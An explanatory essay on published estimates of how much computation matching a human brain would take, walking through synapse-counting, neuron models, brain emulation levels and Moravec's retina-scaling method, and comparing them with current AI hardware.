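# How much computation human-level intelligence needs, and what the estimates imply for AGI research

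## Operations, bits and what it means to match a brain

Since 1950, researchers have published estimates of the brain's computing power, meaning the speed and storage a machine would need to do what a human brain does. These estimates matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do) because they can help researchers decide what to work on. If the hardware for such a machine already exists, only the software is missing, but if it doesn't, a researcher might do better to work on theory now and write the programs later.

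AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that collects estimates, gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, and a few estimates elsewhere go up to about 10³⁰. (10¹² is a trillion, and each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.) AI Impacts has not gone through the literature thoroughly since 2015 and finds some of the entries hard to believe, but a few careless estimates can't explain a spread of eighteen orders of magnitude.

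Most of the spread in the estimates comes from what people decide to count. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a Future of Humanity Institute roadmap for copying a brain into software, shows this by estimating the computation for the same brain at several levels of detail. Each estimate multiplies the number of things to track by the operations each needs per update and the number of updates per second. If the program only follows groups of neurons, with 10¹³ connections between the groups, one operation per connection a hundred times a second comes to 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it follows how protein complexes spread through each small compartment of each cell, it must track 10²¹ quantities, each needing a thousand operations a million times a second, which comes to 10³⁰. Tracking single molecules gives 10⁴³. The roadmap describes its inputs as debatable.

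The choice depends in turn on what "matching a brain" means. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a working copy of a brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) sets a looser standard, which is enough computation to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. A task is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The machine can use any method and doesn't have to be conscious. The answer is a rate because tasks have time limits, and a machine a thousand times too slow would take six weeks to write the same code.

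Talk of computing power "equivalent" to the brain tends to blur these distinctions. Carlsmith points out that it could mean the amount needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by roughly the brain's own method, or with a system that engineers could realistically find. The third meaning deserves more attention than it usually gets, because researchers can only use programs that someone has worked out how to write, even if more efficient ones are possible.

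### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Its dendrites, a tree of branches, collect signals from other cells, and its axon, a single long fibre, carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals. There it can trigger the release of a chemical, a neurotransmitter, into the narrow gap at a synapse, the junction with another neuron. Receptors on the far side bind the neurotransmitter and open channels in the next neuron, which pushes that neuron towards or away from its own threshold. Modellers usually summarise the size of the push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity in both neurons, and long-term memory depends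 on these changes.

The standard count is 86 billion neurons, and it is shakier than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only the statement that the average lies somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. For present purposes none of this matters much. An error of less than a factor of two disappears in a range of eighteen orders of magnitude, and most estimators round to 10¹¹ anyway. (Some count only the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, it holds about 16 billion neurons, a fifth of the total.)

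The number of synapses is less certain. Common estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

The account above also leaves out several features of the brain. Neurons release chemicals that drift through the tissue and alter whole groups of cells. Some neurons connect directly instead of through chemical synapses. The brain contains about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and these may do more than maintenance. Neuroscientists don't know whether a machine has to reproduce any of this to match human performance, and there are reasons to think they won't find out soon. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Eric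 Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe every internal state. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

Because the evidence is thin, an expert's estimate depends heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want a reason to add detail, while others start from the full biology and want a reason to leave anything out. Competent experts can therefore read the same literature and reach estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude.

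### Instructions, FLOPs and bits

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, but estimates differ in what they count as a step. The older literature counts instructions, the individual commands a processor carries out, such as fetching a number, adding two numbers, or jumping to another part of the program if a result is zero. One MIPS is a million instructions per second. Recent work mostly counts FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation, as a set of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these per second, which older texts write as FLOPS. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. Bits measure storage, and bits per second measure traffic.

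There is no fixed conversion rate between MIPS and FLOP/s. A program that sorts names may execute billions of instructions without a single FLOP. Early machines often needed several instructions for one floating-point multiplication, whereas one instruction on a modern chip can perform many. Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two ratings across several decades of computers and found that machines with more MIPS generally had more FLOP/s, but the ratio varied by at least two orders of magnitude. Converting a brain estimate from MIPS to FLOP/s can therefore introduce a hundredfold error, in addition to any uncertainty about the brain itself.

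Measuring in bits creates worse problems, as two estimates in Carlsmith's review show. In 1996, Robert Freitas estimated that the brain's synapses carry about 10¹⁴ bits per second. He divided by 64, because supercomputers handle 64-bit numbers, to get roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed that each signal at a synapse carries five bits and counted every bit as one operation. He also assumed more neurons, more synapses and faster firing than Freitas did, and got 10¹⁷ operations per second. A factor of 64 in the gap between these results comes only from how they convert bits to operations, and neither conversion is well justified.

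Even a figure in FLOP/s should state its precision, meaning the number of bits used for each floating-point number. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits per number, while neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, can use 16 or 8. A chip can do far more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones.

A FLOP/s estimate for the brain is the number of floating-point operations per second that a certain type of machine would need to run a program that produces the right outputs from the inputs. It doesn't imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic, just as counting the FLOPs in a weather forecast doesn't imply that the atmosphere does. The estimate does assume that an ordinary computer could do the brain's tasks, given enough operations. Most scientists accept this, though Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and others have argued for various forms of scepticism.

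People also make the opposite mistake of treating the computation needed to simulate a system as a measure of the computation the system performs. Simulating a pocket calculator molecule by molecule would take vastly more operations than the few additions the calculator performs. The figure of 10⁴³ for the brain is an estimate for this kind of simulation. It may be a reasonable estimate for that purpose, but it is very weak evidence about how much computation thinking requires.

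### What a single speed leaves open

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result gives the same answer in three operations, including the one to get 101. An estimate based on the brain similarly counts the operations used by one method, which may not be the most efficient. If the count is right, that much computation is enough for some program to do what the brain does, but the minimum could be lower by an unknown amount. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. The brain's computation would then be close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

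Running a finished system and training it also take different amounts of computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition neural network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one image. Training it, which meant adjusting its weights over a huge number of examples, took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a billion times as many. A chip that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, with no inefficiency, would classify the image in a ten-thousandth of a second and finish the training in a little over a day. Running computation is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, because the answer has to arrive in time, whereas training computation is measured as a total, in FLOPs, which a researcher with a slow machine can in principle spread over years. Nearly all the classic brain estimates cover only running.

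A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough communication, because a processor does nothing useful while it waits for data, however fast it is. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved memory but required more operations. Storing the weights would still be difficult today. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 125,000 of them just to hold the weights. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and communication are adequate. That is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but it means that nobody can tell from a FLOP/s figure alone which actual computers would do the job.

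### Machines, and who has them

The table gives rough speeds for some past and present machines. The first row is measured in instructions and the others in FLOPs, so it is only roughly comparable with them.

| Machine | Date | Operations per second | Unit and precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical computer of an AI laboratory | 1970s | 10⁶ (1 MIPS) | instructions |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | about 10⁸ | FLOP, 64-bit |
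| Nvidia V100 chip | 2017 | about 10¹⁴ | FLOP, 16-bit |
| Fugaku supercomputer | 2020 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | FLOP, 64-bit |
| Nvidia H100 chip | 2022 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | FLOP, 8-bit |
| Meta Prometheus data center | May 2026 | about 1.5 × 10²¹ | FLOP, 8-bit |

These are mostly peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. The jump from the V100 to the H100 comes partly from using shorter numbers, since the H100 does about half as many operations per second at 16 bits. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue below ten percent in January 2026, with the newer B300 bringing in most of the rest. But the B300 is less than ten times as fast, and the H100 remains the common unit of comparison.

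The last row uses that measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and put Prometheus at the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. It projected 1.1 million for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 from July. Epoch AI expects its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A data center does not necessarily operate as one machine, since its owner may split it among many jobs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the computing hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

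Very few people can use such machines. The top owners on Epoch AI's list are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the listed users are mostly those companies plus OpenAI and Anthropic. No university is among these owners or users. The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so an outsider with a fixed budget quickly falls behind.

Whether hardware is scarce therefore depends on who is using it. Carlsmith puts the price of a V100 in 2020 at about $10,000 and that of Fugaku at roughly $1 billion. An H100 is, very roughly, a billion times as fast as the machine that a whole AI laboratory shared in the 1970s, but a researcher with only one H100 would need about 2,000 years to perform the operations that Prometheus can perform in a day.

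## Counting signals at synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals that arrive at its synapses and charge a fixed number of operations for each. When a neuron fires, the spike travels to every synapse its axon forms, so one spike from a neuron with 5,000 synapses counts as 5,000 signals. For the whole brain, the formula is:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × average spikes per second × operations per signal

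Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals at synapses to estimate when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and five operations per signal, one for each bit. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he reported as 10¹⁷. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together and so carry the same information. From the growth in processor speeds, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Fugaku exceeded that speed in 2020, consistent with his hardware forecast.

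Carlsmith used the same formula with different inputs.

| Factor | Bostrom | Carlsmith, low end | Carlsmith, high end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses in the brain | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

At the low end of Carlsmith's ranges, his result is 25,000 times lower than Bostrom's. The firing rate accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the synapse count and the computation per signal account for a factor of five each. At the high end, the two results nearly agree, but only by luck. Carlsmith's firing rate is still a hundred times lower, but he assumes 20 times as much computation per signal and twice as many synapses, which makes up most of the difference. In the middle of his ranges, 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses each receive a signal about every three seconds, at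 ten FLOPs per signal, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The lower firing rate alone then more than accounts for the gap.

Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this type, published between 1989 and 2017, with results from 10¹² to 10¹⁷. They differ mainly in the assumed numbers of synapses and spikes. Their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, because all nine are wrong if counting signals is the wrong approach.

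### How often neurons fire

The formula uses the average firing rate across all neurons, including inactive ones. Recordings from living brains usually give an average between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, although cells of one fast-spiking type have sustained 338 spikes per second in slices of human cortex.

The best evidence for a low average firing rate comes from the brain's energy use. Each spike lets ions flow across the cell's membrane, and the cell must then use energy to pump them back. Physiologists know how much energy the brain uses, so they can estimate the maximum average rate by dividing the energy available for spikes by the energy each spike uses. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex. When he chose values that all tended to understate the energy per spike, he got only 0.94. By his figures, an average of 1.8 would take more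 energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Bostrom's figure of 100 is almost eight times that, so it can't be right as a long-run average.

Recordings probably overestimate average firing rates too, because experimenters tend to find neurons by noticing their spikes and so miss those that rarely fire. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent" in this sense.

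Carlsmith gave the energy argument the most weight and chose an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10, and a true average of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He also applied a limit calculated for the cortex to the whole brain, although most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex.

The formula also needs the average rate at which signals arrive at a synapse, which no one has measured. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* found no figure for this rate and used the firing rate of neurons instead. This substitution works if neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as those that fire rarely. If they have more, the count is too low, but it would be too low by a factor of 100 only if synapses were very unevenly distributed between the two.

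### What one signal costs

The argument for one FLOP per signal is that a program can simulate a spike's effect with a single addition. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synaptic weight. Since a spike either arrives or doesn't, the program only has to add the weight to the voltage, without multiplying. Eight bits of precision are probably enough, because most estimates of how finely synaptic weights and membrane voltages vary are seven bits or fewer.

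At a real synapse, the push rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and its shape can affect when the next neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per signal to model this. Synapses also don't release neurotransmitter at every spike. Some release it less than a tenth of the time, and others more than nine tenths. A program can imitate this with a random number, which takes little computation, unless the brain manipulates the randomness in some complicated way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered that an open question. Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOPs to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for things he might have missed.

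A bigger assumption is that a synapse needs no computation until a signal arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of signals. Skipping idle synapses therefore lowers the estimate by more than any plausible correction to the other inputs would raise it. A large IBM simulation did this in 2009, updating its neurons at every time step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. Much AI hardware, however, still does the multiplication when the input is zero. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain, which seems right, but anyone planning to run such a program on existing chips would have to solve it.

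### Firing decisions, learning and the overall estimate

Carlsmith's count was part of a larger investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. It grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then one of the organisation's technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He put the most weight on modelling the brain's mechanisms. The other three were based on scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can imitate, physical limits on energy, and the brain's internal communication. He didn't seek a representative sample of neuroscientists, and he warned that the people he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures.

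He argues that a program can leave out most of the biology because what happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. If the program gets those signals right, it can ignore everything else. Besides the signals at synapses, it must model when each neuron fires, how the brain learns, and what any other kinds of signal do.

There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second to decide whether it fires, while the average synapse gets a signal only once every one to ten seconds. These two differences roughly cancel, so how much computation the firing decisions add depends on the model of the neuron.

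| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple threshold, checked every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two equations | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1,200,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how the ion channels open and close, with the whole cell treated as a single compartment. Eugene Izhikevich claimed that his equations can reproduce the same types of firing with much less computation. Carlsmith took Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and considered Hodgkin–Huxley more than is necessary, and he thinks many computational neuroscientists would agree.

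Some evidence supports this. Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner found in 2005 that a simple model could predict 96 percent of a detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. In tests on real cells in a dish, simple models have predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, where most of the complications would be. It is also unknown how accurate a prediction has to be, because nobody knows what most neurons' spikes are for.

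The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because researchers don't agree on how the brain learns. Some changes are too rare to add much to the total. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of the small spines on dendrites disappeared and formed over two weeks. Synaptic weights change more often. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it, takes perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, adds about as much compute as running the network takes. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, in which each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the compute needed by up to 30.

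Several experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal for learning. Carlsmith adopted that range, though he called learning one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagreed with counting only synapses, suggesting that the brain may also tune its ion channels. Ion channels are far more numerous than synapses, so a budget based on them would be much larger.

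Signals at synapses, firing decisions and learning are each assigned at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so adding them together hardly changes the range. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed, with a probability below 10 percent. These probabilities are one person's judgement after weighing all four methods, not the result of a calculation, and they leave a fair chance that the answer lies in the six orders of magnitude between the two figures.

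Carlsmith judged the arguments for a figure below 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ to be stronger than those for a figure above it. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the main arguments for a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and redundant, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary. Evolution was also limited to slow parts that can grow and repair themselves, and it could never restart the design from scratch. The researcher Steven Byrnes also argues for a lower figure.

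### How complicated one neuron is

The strongest challenge to these figures comes from dendrites. They combine signals in ways that depend on where and when the signals arrive, and they can produce spikes of their own. In the simplest models, they only carry signals to the cell body. One set of recordings in living animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies.

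Amodei argued that modeling nonlinear dendrites needn't take much more computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function (one whose output isn't proportional to its input). At one FLOP per addition and ten for the function, that takes 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendrite is a branching tree, so it can't have more places where branches combine than it has inputs. Even with one function for every input, the number of FLOPs would rise only about elevenfold.

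This calculation counts every input at every time step. If the program only processes signals that arrive, the dendrites add much more computation relative to the synapses. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one signal per second gets an average of one signal per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. A hundred branches that each need a ten-FLOP calculation every millisecond would add 1,000 FLOPs. So the dendrites add little computation only if a few branches are enough or if the program can skip idle branches as well as idle synapses. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a few branches would be enough.

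In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested the complexity of a neuron directly. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer to account for about 95 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effects last unusually long and depend on the local voltage. When they removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

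The large network performs about ten million multiplications and ten million additions per simulated millisecond, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell. At that rate, 10¹¹ cells would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

But the network's size is only an upper bound, as its designers acknowledged, because a smaller design might do the same job. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues introduced a model built more like a neuron, with slowly fading internal memories and branches that combine inputs before the cell body does. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers, compared with about ten million in the original network. If the new model uses each number about once per millisecond, as the original does, the figure for the whole brain falls to around 2 × 10¹⁸.

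The detailed model of the pyramidal cell, scaled up to a whole brain, would itself take very roughly 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Two successive attempts to reproduce the same cell's output have therefore reduced the computation needed by a factor of around a million, and there is no reason to think the more efficient one is the most efficient possible. The remaining figure still exceeds 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so dendrites may still raise the estimate somewhat, but the 2021 result does not seem to be good evidence for 10²¹.

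As with a simulated pocket calculator, the amount of computation needed to predict a neuron is weak evidence of what the neuron itself can do. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell to do something that normally takes a network of this size, such as telling handwritten digits apart. If it could learn that, the case for high estimates would become much stronger. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cell could.

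### Other cells and other signals

At least some glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, help process information. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions are failing and eventually trigger a change in behaviour. But glia are unlikely to change the estimate much. They are about as numerous as neurons (the older claim that they outnumber neurons ten to one appears to be wrong), so if each needed as much computation as a neuron in Izhikevich's model, the computation needed to model cells would only double. They probably need less, since many of their known responses take seconds.

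Chemicals that drift through the tissue are slower still. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a larger signalling molecule, and the packet then affects a whole population of cells instead of one neighbour. These chemicals matter a great deal to behaviour and can change how an entire circuit responds. But a program can represent them with a few slow variables shared by many cells, and updating those takes very little computation compared with processing 10¹⁴ signals per second. A process would have to be fast, local and widespread to change the estimate much, and no known candidate clearly meets all three conditions.

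Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the brain computes with quantum states in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside its cells. If they are right, counting synaptic signals would leave out the main part of the brain's computation. Max Tegmark argued in reply in 1999 that the warm, wet surroundings would destroy such states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to act.

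### More detail, more operations

People who want to copy a brain, rather than match its performance, can leave out less of the biology. The table shows the levels between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It also includes Bostrom's figure for the Blue Brain project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a small column of cortex with realistically shaped neurons.

| What the program tracks | FLOP/s for a brain in real time | Source |
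| --- | --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 roadmap |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2008 roadmap |
| Neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Bostrom |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each cell | 10²⁵ | 2008 roadmap |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2008 roadmap |
| How those complexes spread through the cell | 10³⁰ | 2008 roadmap |

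None of these figures is precise. Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's inputs for individual spikes multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The Blue Brain computer provided 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for 10,000 neurons, or about two billion FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Bostrom's 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s covers 10¹⁰ neurons, which is closer to the number in the cortex alone than to the number in the whole brain.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees placed the level of detail an emulation needs somewhere between individual spikes and small molecules, which would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. They weren't a random sample of neuroscientists. Meta's Prometheus, with a peak of about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, is over a thousand times faster than the lower figure and thousands of times slower than the upper one. Whether the hardware for an emulation already exists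 therefore depends almost entirely on which molecules the emulation must simulate.

Seventeen years after the roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still listed the necessary level of detail as a central unsolved question, though much else had improved. Researchers could simulate an entire insect nervous system on a single graphics chip and had run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters. Models based on the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduced specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduced the known activity of some circuits.

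For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware bottlenecks were memory and the connections between chips, no longer processing speed. Bostrom had expected processing speed to be the tighter limit, largely because of the firing rate he assumed. He allowed about one byte of memory per synapse and 100 signals per second, so the processor would use each byte 100 times a second. At Carlsmith's rates, it would use each byte at most once a second. Lower rates reduce the processing required but not the memory, because the number of synapses stays the same. A single H100 can in principle perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, but at one byte per synapse, the weights would fill the memory of between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s.

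An emulation also needs data that nobody has. Reconstructing a neuron and its connections cost an estimated $16,500 in the original *C. elegans* work and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strong each connection is, and researchers very rarely have both wiring and activity data from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first collecting everything possible about worms, fish larvae and flies, to find out which details a model can leave out. If that works, it would also be the first real test of the estimates in the table.

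### Simulating a brain and doing its work

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain by whatever means, and an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes behind them. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

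Carlsmith asks only that a machine do a brain's work, which doesn't require meeting either standard. The machine doesn't have to write the same software as a particular person or remember the same childhood, so the high figures in the table aren't requirements for AGI. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same distinction. It allows a thousand transistor operations for the useful work of one spike and explicitly excludes simulating the neuron's chemistry. The thousand is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real number.

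Small circuits show how much more computation it can take to simulate neurons than to reproduce what they do. One neuron in the locust helps it jump away from approaching objects. Neuroscientists think the ion channels in the neuron's dendrites and cell body together take logarithms, add and multiply. A realistic simulation of the channels would need a great many operations, but a program that uses the formula needs only a handful. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles, and very different settings of the neurons and synapses produce nearly the same rhythm. A program could probably generate these rhythms without simulating any neurons. But Eve Marder, who has studied this circuit closely, told Carlsmith that some of its biological detail keeps the transitions between rhythms smooth, and most computer models can't reproduce those transitions.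 A simpler program that generates the right rhythms may therefore still miss something else the circuit does.

Shortcuts also require knowing what the neurons do. Someone had to find out what the locust neuron computes before anyone could write the short program, and nobody has done this for most of the human brain. In 1998, Bostrom expected that a program could eventually replace whole modules of 1,000 neurons and use much less computation than simulating each neuron. But he noted that if researchers had to build a complete working brain model to learn what the modules do, the shortcut would arrive only after human-level AI already existed, so the first such system would need the computation for the full simulation.

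## Scaling up from the parts of the brain that computers can imitate

Counting signals requires judging which biological details matter. What Carlsmith calls the functional method avoids that judgement. A researcher picks a part of the brain whose job a computer program can already do, measures how much computation the program uses, and multiplies by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. If a program needs 10¹² operations per second to do the job of a thousandth of the brain, doing the whole brain's job should take about 10¹⁵.

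The measurement can be made even on a slow computer. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes programs that took about an hour at 10 million instructions per second (MIPS) to find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene. That is about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ instructions, so a robot would need roughly 10,000 MIPS to get the answer within four seconds.

The method assumes that the program does everything the region does, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the region does. Both assumptions are doubtful, and most of the disagreement over the results comes from one or the other.

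### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is anatomically part of the brain, neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and its processing resembles the first steps of robot vision. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers a small patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion).

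In Moravec's experience, a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one motion. His calculation for the retina was:

100 instructions per detection × 10⁶ detections per image × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He chose ten images per second because people can't tell frames apart much faster than that, though he acknowledged that they can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. He estimated that the brain, at about 1,500 cubic centimetres, has 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by 100,000 gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

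That is 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Moravec conceded that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom expected the same shortcut to become available eventually.

The retina has about 10⁸ neurons, so Moravec's 10⁹ instructions per second come to only ten per neuron. By scaling with volume, he therefore assumed that the average neuron elsewhere in the brain does a hundred times as much work as a retinal neuron. His reason was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger, but no program has tested the hundredfold increase.

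If the estimate of 10¹⁴ is right, processing speed stopped being an obstacle for individual researchers some years ago, since a single V100, which costs around $10,000, is that fast. Moravec predicted that computers fast enough for humanlike robots, with "brains" costing about $1,000, would appear in the 2020s. If one FLOP does about as much as one of his instructions, he was not far off about the hardware.

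### Checking the result against chess

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue used special-purpose chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec calculated that a general-purpose computer would need 3 million MIPS to process chess moves as quickly as Deep Blue, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. The two players were nearly equal, so the figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which Moravec found plausible.

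But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate of the brain's computing speed that he wanted to check. Kasparov's efficiency would be 30 percent if the brain were equivalent to 10¹³ instructions per second, and 0.003 percent if it were equivalent to 10¹⁷. Neither figure is obviously implausible for a brain that evolved to do other things.

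Moravec's own figures imply a far lower efficiency for another task. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. By the same reasoning, the brain's efficiency at that task is below one part in 10¹⁴. Moravec also remarked that hardly anyone except Kasparov could manage 1/30 at chess. Because the efficiency can vary so widely, almost any estimate of the brain's power will pass the test.

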